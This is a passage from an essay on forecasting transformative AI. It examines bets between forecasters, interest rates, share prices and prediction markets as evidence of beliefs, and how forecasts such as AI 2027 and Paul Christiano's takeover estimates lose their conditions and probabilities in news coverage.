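| Brundage and Marcus, 2024 | $20,000 against $2,000, to charity | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | 91% on paper |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho, 2026 | $60,000 against $240,000, plus inflation | US output per person rises 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | 20% |

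The economist Bryan Caplan has the best-known record of betting against dramatic change. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* treats that bet as mainly one on interest rates. Doubling $100 in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan thought it very unlikely that ordinary investments would pay as much. Yudkowsky's motives were also mixed. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would strongly prefer the world to survive and was trying to use Caplan's perfect betting record to help bring that about. The $100 bet was therefore not a clean test of belief in doom, because it was partly a loan and partly a joke.

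Greg Colbourn, an activist against AI development, later took $250 from Caplan on the same terms, with $500 plus inflation due on 1 January 2030. Because Colbourn has less time before repaying double, he needs a higher credence than Yudkowsky did to break even. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, between Colbourn and Grilo, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Colbourn had put AGI at most five years away, with about a 90% chance that it would lead to doom, while Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and expected to win more for animal welfare charities. Colbourn then offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to cover a loss, but he had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment.

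Grilo has kept open the $10,000 offer, which covers bets against short timelines or anything they supposedly imply. Grilo repeated it, for instance, in an introduction to the economist Benjamin Jones's review of a report on explosive growth. Grilo has also asked Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt to suggest a bet that would benefit both sides.

In bets on economic growth, stakes tied to share prices can help keep v from falling, but only if share prices keep up with the economy. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan agreed to pay Matthew Barnett the later value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Under the bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if world output either quadruples or halves. No single v applies to that bet, because a dollar would be worth less than usual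 after a quadrupling and more than usual after a halving. Karnofsky lets Caplan judge the result.

The largest of these bets has the most careful wording. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and it counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics later include AI systems. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. This matters for v, because the winners would be paid near the beginning of an explosion, when Americans might be only 15% or 20% richer than the year before. If v is 0.8, the believers need a credence of at least 24% instead of 20%. There is no escrow, however, so only Ho's reputation backs his promise to pay $200,000 if he loses.

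Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) repeats its author's description of a bet as "a tax on bullshit", but accepts that both sides are sincere and would take Moll's side. The odds imply that those betting on explosive growth by 2033 think it at least 20% likely, and that Moll and Ho think it at most 20% likely. Even Moll might therefore hold a credence of 15%, which many economists would consider very high.

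We learn much less from the odds in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, both pledge to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, far below the 91% that the stakes suggest. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help, so AI has to do at least one of these. The judges may have to decide whether the mathematical results of 2026 count as Nobel-calibre science.

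Many offers never become bets. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AI predictions in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. A later challenge concerned Musk's forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2025, and Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor raised it to $10 million. A billionaire who ignores such an offer shows little about his beliefs, because the money hardly matters to him.

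Sceptics have lost bets too. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet on a list of achievements, such as scoring above 80% on the MMLU exam questions and winning an Olympiad gold medal. To shorten the wait, they offered to replace one long bet with a series of two-year contracts. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, they would win the shorter version if no more than one item on the list had happened by the end of 2025. By February 2025, the market's users gave them an 8% chance of winning.

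Odds can work well when v is close to 1, as a bet on the opposite outcome shows. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one side staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which breaks even at a probability of 17%. A crash requires two of three conditions, including yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI and below $400 million at Anthropic. Both companies now earn many times those amounts, so the pessimist is about to lose. A crash would not have made the $25,000 less useful, so the odds were a fair guide to what the pessimist believed.

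Some betting sites restrict the odds, which limits what a bet can reveal. Gwern points out in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the Long Bets website allows only even odds. Two people who give an event probabilities of 10% and 40% disagree by a factor of four, but they can't bet with each other there because both expect the event not to happen.

### Living as if the number were true

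People also judge whether someone is sincere by how they act. The charge, as worded in Zvi's newsletter in November 2026, is "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." By this argument, someone who expects transformative AI within five years should stop saving for old age, borrow heavily and bet against the market.

Suppose a forecaster with a credence of 50% values each dollar in a pension at $1 if transformative AI doesn't arrive and 20 cents if it does (v = 0.2). The expected value of each dollar is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 cents. If an employer matches every contribution, the forecaster gets $1.20 of value for each dollar paid in. At a credence of 95%, the figure with the match is 48 cents, and the forecaster should stop contributing. Continuing to pay into a pension is therefore evidence against a sincere 95% but not against a sincere 50%. However, someone who thinks AI will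 destroy wages but leave savings intact should save more than a sceptic would.

The economist Tyler Cowen asks believers in doom why they don't short the market, or bet that prices will fall. Shapira's notes to an October 2026 discussion, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, include a valuation in which a believer in doom could still pay 20 times earnings for shares, but Shapira concedes that Cowen has a point about interest rates.

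That point comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who in January 2023 advised people who expect transformative AI soon to borrow at low rates or short long-term government bonds. They note that Paul Christiano had written publicly about holding such a position. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, and long-term bonds lose the most. A fund of inflation-linked bonds with an average life of about 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points.

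Someone who believes transformative AI is near can still reasonably decline the bet. Rates may fall before they rise, forcing the investor to sell at a loss, and they may never rise if AI arrives suddenly and is fatal. The bet can also make money for reasons other than AI. The real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% on 31 March 2026. By the same rule of thumb, the bonds lost about 23%, so someone who followed the advice may well have made money. But in the podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

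Other behavior fits the stated beliefs better. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they believe something like another industrial revolution is close. A career move is better evidence than a small bet because more is at stake, though a job at an AI company also pays well if the belief is wrong.

### Prediction markets

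On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. The contract's rules define the event, so they are worth reading before the price. In late 2025, traders could bet on whether OpenAI would announce by 2030 that it had achieved AGI, and The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that the odds had been declining. Because OpenAI decides what it announces, the odds could have fallen because traders came to expect slower progress or because they thought the company had become more reluctant to use the term.

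Even with perfect rules, a five-year price would be hard to interpret. Suppose some traders are believers, who give the event a 50% chance and have a v of 0.2, and the rest are sceptics, who are certain it won't happen. The exchange holds their money until the deadline and pays no interest, while they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so a certain dollar in five years is worth about 78 cents today. A believer will pay at most 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.78, or about 8 cents, for a "yes" contract, and a sceptic will pay at most 78 cents for a "no" contract. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay out $1, so the exchange needs the two sides to put up $1 between them. These traders offer only 86 cents, so they can't trade despite their disagreement.

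The price could be anywhere between 8 and 22 cents without giving either group a reason to correct it. A reader who saw 20 cents might conclude that traders put the probability at 20%, though none of them did. If the exchange paid full interest, a sceptic would sell at any price above zero and a believer would buy at up to 10 cents. Trade would resume, but at a price far below the believers' credence.

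Delay matters much less for short contracts, since three months' interest at 5% a year is just over 1%. Money also keeps its value if the event is only a new model or a company's restructuring. Traders gave Google's models a high chance of leading before Gemini 3 came out, but they still make mistakes. They put only a 24% chance on OpenAI abandoning its non-profit structure and were surprised when it restructured. A forecaster can use short contracts to check the early steps of a forecast, but for the five-year question itself, a price is at best a rough lower limit on the probability believers assign. Metaculus, which involves no money, avoids these distortions but gives its users less reason to be careful.

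### Why interest rates should rise

The fall in the value of money that spoils bets should be visible elsewhere. If people expect a dollar to matter much less to them in five years, they have less reason to save it, and borrowers must offer more interest to get it. Economists summarise this in a savings equation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, partly because they might not live to spend their savings. σ measures how strongly they want to avoid being poor in one period and rich in another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%.

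Interest rates are attractive as a forecast of transformative AI because it hardly matters whether investors expect the outcome to be good or bad. Both push rates up, since explosive growth raises g, the growth rate of consumption, and a risk of extinction raises ρ, the rate at which people discount the future.

The v from the betting formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With credence p, a bond that pays a dollar in five years is worth (1 − p) + pv times what it would otherwise be worth. This illustrative table shows how much that adds to the annual five-year interest rate if all bond traders share the same p and v.

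| Value of a dollar afterwards (v) | Credence 10% | Credence 20% | Credence 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.7 points | +3.5 points | +10.8 points |
| 0.5 | +1.0 points | +2.1 points | +5.9 points |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.9 points | −3.6 points | −7.8 points |

Chow and colleagues built a fuller model, in which friendly transformative AI brings 30% growth and hostile AI brings extinction. In this model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, with the same yearly chance after that, would add 13 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. A 20% chance by 2043 would add 1.1 points, and a 10% chance would add 0.5 points. In the data they examined, real rates had never exceeded 5%. They concluded in 2023 that investors were assigning a very low probability to transformative AI within ten years.

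That conclusion holds even though the 30-year rate in March 2026 was the highest in 20 to 25 years. Even if AI caused the whole 1.15-point rise since 2022, the model would imply roughly a 20% chance by 2043, or about 5% in any five-year period at a constant hazard rate.

### Evidence for and against the bond argument

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates in two sets of data. They compared inflation-linked bonds in four countries with later growth, and used professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries over 30 years to estimate real rates elsewhere. None of those countries grew at anything like 30%, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extending it far beyond the data.

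The evidence on extinction is thinner, since nobody can observe how a bond market behaves before one. There is some evidence that individuals invest less in their future when they expect shorter lives. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. However, someone facing a shared catastrophe might plan only for the futures in which they survive. If most savers think like that, fear of extinction won't raise interest rates much.

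Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth consists partly of products that don't exist yet, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more now so that they can afford them later. Inequality could also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues had already addressed inequality, arguing that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices and that growth of 30% could hardly leave most people behind.

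Maresca's two models show that the effect of AI on interest rates depends heavily on who gains. In the 2025 model, competition for a share of automated labour substantially raises interest rates before the AI arrives. In a newer model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. This resembles the bottom row of the table above. If the people who set the price of bonds expect AI to leave them poorer, they will want to hold more safe savings.

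Actual bond yields have moved in that direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term US yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier.

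If the releases had fallen on random days in each year, a change this large would have appeared in the 15 trading days on either side of a release about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, which most economists wouldn't count as significant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that adding these releases to the sample makes the total effect hard to tell from zero.

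If the effect is real, its meaning is unclear. With σ at 2, the savings equation implies that the average fall corresponds to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. It would be strange for investors to expect less growth, or to think extreme outcomes less likely, whenever AI improves faster than expected. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the fall means that investors expect less growth. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. Others suggest that AI will enrich people who save a large share of their income, and that their savings will push rates down.

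Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, which is a much weaker claim than a probability estimate. The dispute over whether good news about AI raises or lowers yields also weakens the earlier argument. If such news can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors are ignoring AI.

Low real interest rates are still some evidence against a near-term acceleration in growth. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability of a tenfold acceleration by 2031, and thinks there is a 40% chance that real rates would already be above 5% if it were coming and a 2% chance if it weren't. Seeing rates below 5% should then lower the estimate to about 13%. The same forecaster should lower their probability of AGI by less, because AGI might take years to affect consumption. Halperin uses interest rates to argue against 30% growth in the near future, but says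 it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

### Share prices and investment

People often cite the rise in AI companies' shares as proof that investors expect a transformation. In theory the effect could go either way. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth its dividend divided by r − g. Substituting the savings equation for r gives

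price ÷ dividend = 1/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

When σ is 1, growth drops out of the formula because the effects of higher dividends and higher interest rates cancel. With ρ at 1% and σ at 2, raising growth from 2% to 5% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to 17 times. With σ below 1, faster growth raises the price. Chow and colleagues add that fear of extinction would lower share prices while hope of growth might raise them, so the same price could reflect both expectations or neither.

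A single company's share price is even less informative about the date of AGI. It can soar because investors expect the company to take business from rivals, even if the economy grows no faster. In February 2026 a widely read essay imagined AI destroying white-collar jobs by 2028, and the stock market fell at about the same time. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. It could equally show how strongly they react to a vivid story, and Halperin doubted that the essay's economics were coherent.

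Spending on data centres is a more direct sign of what companies expect, and Sarma and colleagues treat it as informed bets by people with money at stake. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who argue that large technology firms' investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth, with great uncertainty. But a data centre can repay its cost even if AI becomes only a very large ordinary industry. Halperin considers it entirely plausible that the outcome will resemble the internet boom of the late 1990s, with AI companies' revenue still growing very fast but the economy coming nowhere near 30% growth over the next five years.

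## Stating the probability in public

Bets and bond yields show little of what people believe about transformative AI, so most forecasts reach the public as a sentence in an essay, a lecture or a headline, which other people then shorten. Forecasters can't stop this, but they can write a statement that someone can grade later and that keeps more of its meaning when journalists shorten it.

### The parts of a gradable statement

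A gradable statement gives the event, the deadline, the probability, any conditions and the date of the forecast. It should also name evidence that could appear before the deadline and would change the forecaster's mind, so that readers don't have to wait years to start judging the forecast.

Few public predictions include all of this. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science policy office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Late that year Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, tried to restate the prediction in terms that could be clearly proved wrong.

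| Part | Anthropic's version | Greenblatt's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | AI that can do virtually all AI research without people, the remote scientific work of a company in most fields, and most white-collar work done remotely |
| Deadline | "Late 2026 or early 2027" | The start of July 2027 |
| Probability | "We expect" | About 50% |
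| Conditions | None | The AI must be able to do the work, even if regulation or a shortage of chips keeps it from doing all of it at once |
| Date made | March 2025 | The same; a co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed something similar in September 2025 |
| Early signs | AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 and nearly all of it by about March 2026 | A timeline of what AI should be able to do in each quarter of 2026 |

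The restatement still leaves one case unclear. Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do "any of these" by July 2027, but AI might by then be able to automate AI research and still be poor at other white-collar work. He treats automating AI research as the minimum, so Anthropic's prediction would probably count as correct in that case. He also had to guess what the company meant, and asked to be corrected if he was wrong.

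The missing probability matters most when the forecast is graded. Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving on time. If Anthropic meant 50%, an on-time arrival would favour its forecast over his by about 8 to 1, and a miss would favour his by 1.9 to 1. But some statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a figure closer to 25%. In that case a miss would favour Greenblatt's forecast by only 1.25 to 1, and the company could fairly reply that it had never claimed much.

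Readers can already check the prediction against the quarterly timeline. Greenblatt estimated that for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI would have to succeed by September 2026 at most engineering tasks that take a good engineer many months. To compare this with public data, he suggested halving METR's time horizons. The 27 hours that METR reported in November become 13.5 hours, or less than two working days, so AI is far behind that schedule. But the 27-hour figure is above the 16 hours that Greenblatt's own reading of the trend gave for the end of 2026. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but it gives both sides some evidence before the deadline. Greenblatt also asked people who endorse the prediction to admit it if they turn out to be wrong.

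The State of AI Report's forecast "AGI 2027" can't be judged consistently, because the report didn't define AGI. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed, so they could mark the forecast correct today. Someone using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition might look at the same AI in 2028 and mark it wrong. The year is just as unclear, since it could be a deadline, a median or the most likely date.

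### Words and numbers

Many forecasters prefer words such as "likely" because a number seems more precise than their judgment, but readers then have to guess the number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and that an official who read the estimate had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

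Readers can misjudge probability words even when a published key defines them. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's key, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, and varied with their views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the word, readers came closer to the intended meaning and agreed more with one another. Budescu and other colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

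Stating a probability in words also loses information that good forecasters have. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories, as a scale of words does, and found that the rounding made them less accurate.

These experiments concerned wars, elections and the climate, and a forecaster of transformative AI may not be able to tell 30% from 35%. But 5% and 30% are far apart, and "possible" can mean either. Someone who finds "30%" too exact can write "about 30%, and I could be talked into anything from 15% to 50%".

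### The reception of *AI 2027*

The title *AI 2027* gives a single year, and the uncertainty appears only in the text. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, though 2027 was still his most likely year. Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group had kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change".

Alexander said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the median outcome for a forecast like this is "being totally humiliated". He thought the forecast was still worth making because company leaders kept predicting AGI within three years, and people who knew AI only as a chatbot found that crazy. In his view, a month-by-month story could show them the steps in between. The scenario had two endings, partly because the writers feared that a single one would make them look more confident than they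 were.

Readers focused on the year anyway. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases, and that its name drew more of that attention to the date than the group had expected. Some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median forecast. US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to the scenario in an interview that May about an AI arms race with China. Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian retelling of a Guardian article.

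That article appeared after the group had published new forecasts with later dates. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and tportal's said he had warned that the world would end by 2027 and then changed his mind. Nobody in the group had predicted the end of the world by 2027. In the scenario's worse ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Further down, both tportal and the Romanian version, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, mentioned that 2027 had been only a most likely date.

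Some specialists saw the new dates as part of a wider shift towards later forecasts. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many people had pushed back their timelines over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He also thought people were starting to realise how much inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, thought the term AGI had become less useful because AI systems were already fairly general.

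In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a correction to coverage in several newspapers. It said they had mixed up modes and medians, implied that the group had once been confident of 2027, and credited Kokotajlo with results based on Lifland's inputs. The group's website had displayed Lifland's version by default, with a note saying so. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't given much prominence to its old medians or its new mode. It changed the website to display Kokotajlo's version and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. In April, when the dates moved earlier, the group used the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and announced a tentative plan to publish revisions every quarter, which would make each change less of a news event.

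After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast on 10 November under the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They were much more careful in the text, where they described their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher as "likely" and conditional on no slowdown, and warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors. The headline gives no probability or condition, and "intelligence explosion" is vaguer than the milestone in the text. The group had spent January correcting newspapers for reporting a most likely year as a firm date, and this headline could lead readers to make the same mistake.

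Here is the headline in gradable form. The 60%, the three-month rule and the arrangements for judging are invented.

> As of 10 November 2026, we give a 60% chance that by 31 December 2027 at least one AI company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning the company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This assumes that no government or company delays leading AI development by three months or more to make it safer. Three researchers from outside our group will judge the outcome by 30 June 2028. We will lower the figure to 40% if METR finds in mid-2027 that AI is speeding up progress by no more than it did in October 2026, and raise it to 70% if METR finds a larger speed-up.

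The last two figures also commit the group to a one-in-three chance that METR will find no increase, because they average out to 60% only with that chance. Anyone who thinks that outcome much more or less likely can object straight away. The group should also publish an unconditional figure. If there is a 20% chance of a delay, and a 5% chance of reaching the milestone despite a delay, 60% becomes 49%, and "likely" would no longer be the right word.

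Lifland's own verdict on *AI 2027*, given before the November update, was mostly favourable. He thought many readers had rightly moved towards believing that AGI could come soon. He was disappointed that so few had written good alternative scenarios, which had been one of the aims, and he accepted some of the criticism of the timelines model. Marcus's complaint that the scenario is fiction is true of its details, many of which Lifland himself described as individually unlikely. It applies less well to the probabilities, which the group published separately and readers can grade.

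It's hard to know whether a more cautious title would have done better. Lifland recalled that at some point before the April revision, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, so even the most optimistic member of the group then thought the title was about 80% likely to prove too early. A title that will probably look wrong is a strange choice for people who want the public to trust their forecasts, but one that said "2030s, quite possibly sooner" might not have reached the vice president.

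### From a lecture in Toronto to the headlines

Conditions and definitions can disappear within days, even when a speaker states them clearly. On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the first of three public lectures in Toronto named after Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wants to stop them is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

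Christiano gave no overall probability. He had no quantitative model and no set of comparable events, so any number would be a subjective opinion. But if people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way, he thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real figure was much lower, because developers wouldn't go as fast as possible, but he considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

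Hinton spoke two days later. *That's Terrifying* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but had now heard from Christiano that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". He planned to pass this on that Friday in Dublin, where he was due to address the heads of the EU's 27 governments. The 18-month figure probably came from Christiano's second lecture, in which he saw "material risk even within the next six to 18 months" (BetaKit, 2026).

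"Material risk" had become "might happen", which is a small change. The larger change is that "this stuff" could mean AI that is smarter than people or AI that has taken over, and Christiano's estimates for the two are far apart. In a podcast interview that month, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He put the risk of losing control of AI within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

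News sites changed the claim further. Linda Ikeji's Blog's *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026) attributed its headline to the "Godfather of AI", Hinton's nickname, but the three years were Christiano's and referred to a takeover. The article also dated the lectures a week late. Head Topics' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years* likewise credited Hinton and replaced takeover with extinction, and it added its own condition that governments could prevent the disaster by regulating immediately. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, kept the condition on the coin flip but attached it to the three-year deadline, which Christiano hadn't explicitly done.

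| Who | What might happen | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first lecture | A takeover ("high risk") | Three years | Realistic policy responses |
| Christiano, first lecture | A takeover ("coin flip") | Not stated | AI built as fast and as easily as possible |
| Hinton, quoted by Freedom Bunker | "This stuff" | 18 months | None |
| Linda Ikeji's Blog, headline | AI wipes out humans | Three years | None |
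| Head Topics | AI wipes out humans | Three years | No immediate regulation |
| Myle | A takeover ("coin flip") | Three years | AI built as fast as possible |

Other journalists kept the conditions. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) explained what Christiano meant by a takeover, when his 50% estimate applied and why he distrusted any single figure. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) did much the same in three paragraphs, so even a short article can include the conditions.

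People who agree with a forecast shorten it too. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published recording of Christiano's lectures, first described the risk as perhaps as high as 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", which is a weaker condition than building AI as fast as possible. Shortly afterwards he urged listeners to help drive the risk "down from 50%", with no condition. The version in thezvi kept the condition but replaced the takeover with a 50% chance that "things end disastrously".

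Suppose there is a 30% chance that companies build AI as fast as they can, and the risk of a takeover is 50% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then 22%. Someone who hears "50%" without the condition would think the speaker's estimate of the overall risk is more than twice what it is.

Deadlines get left out just as easily. In December 2024 Hinton put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20% within 30 years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", adding that nobody knows how to estimate it, as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. At a constant hazard rate, his earlier figures equal about 3% to 7% per decade, so his estimate had risen. Freedom Bunker gives his view as 10% to 20% without a deadline, which makes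 it look unchanged.

In 2023 Paul Christiano told an interviewer that there was a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and perhaps a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune's headline, *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023), gave the lower figure with no date. Later that year the show notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* listed his timelines as "40% by 2040, 15% by 2030", without naming the event. To find out whether he has become more worried since 2023, a reader has to go back to the recordings.

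Speakers can make such cuts harder by putting the condition and the number in the same sentence. "If companies build AI as fast as they can, there's about a 50% chance that it takes over" is short enough to quote whole. In the lecture, the coin flip came several sentences after the three-year warning, which made the two easy to combine.

### What a public number costs

The most obvious risk is that people stop listening if the date passes without the event. Audiences tend to remember the predicted event and forget that the forecaster gave it only a 30% chance. Others may lose credibility too, such as researchers who warn about the same dangers without giving a date. Forecasters can defend themselves much better afterwards if the original headline gave both the 30% chance and the 70% chance of a miss.

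Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton in September as "not grounded on science", Freedom Bunker reports. Huang is right that no experiment produced the figure, but planners still need a rough number. Stating that a figure is a judgement, as Christiano did, helps prevent readers from mistaking it for a measurement.

People who put their name to a number may start to defend it. The AI Futures Project has mostly avoided this, since in 2025 its members moved their dates later and in 2026 they moved them earlier. Still, the words "after all" could make readers suspect that the group was pleased to return to the date in its title. In a reaction quoted by Zvi, Kokotajlo said he felt "scared, sad, and angry".

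Forecasters may also have a financial interest in what they predict. Anthropic benefits if investors believe that it will soon build something extraordinary, and it made its prediction in a document meant to influence government policy. Infobae reports Gizmodo's remark that some safety groups raise funds and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked losing millions of dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander told Dwarkesh Podcast that he took this as a strong sign of honesty. Readers can seldom determine a forecaster's motives, but they can prefer forecasts that someone will grade, because a company that exaggerates in such a forecast will eventually have to explain a miss.

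A forecast can also make the world more dangerous if governments respond to it by racing. The evidence is thin, but the Dublin summit shows how this might happen. According to Freedom Bunker, the leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, and the other outside speaker, the head of the French AI company Mistral, was there to talk about competitiveness. Someone already worried about falling behind could hear "18 months" as a reason to hurry. Vance, who brought up the arms race in *AI 2027*, could take that scenario the same way, even though its worse ending is what happens if nobody stops racing. Forecasters can reduce the risk by saying what they want governments to do. Lifland and colleagues used the introduction that gave their forecast to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, though a government may accept the date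 and ignore the advice.

Some people will build their plans around the date. Zvi rejects any plan that needs time beyond 2027, and any plan that assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. The table gives an invented example of a charity deciding how fast to spend its money, with the good the money does scored out of 100.

| Plan | Value if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | Value if it arrives later | Expected value at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
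|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything by the end of 2027 | 100 | 20 | 36 | 60 | 84 |
| Spread it over ten years | 20 | 100 | 84 | 60 | 36 |
| Do half of each | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A charity that heard only "2027" might spend everything by the end of that year. If the forecaster had meant a 20% chance, the charity would get less than half the value of spreading the money out. If it knew the probability, it could choose sensibly between the two plans. If it didn't trust the probability, it could spend half the money by the end of 2027 and spread out the rest, which would give it a value of at least 70 in either case. Most of the harm from a wrong date therefore comes from publishing the date without its probability.

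### What silence and vagueness cost

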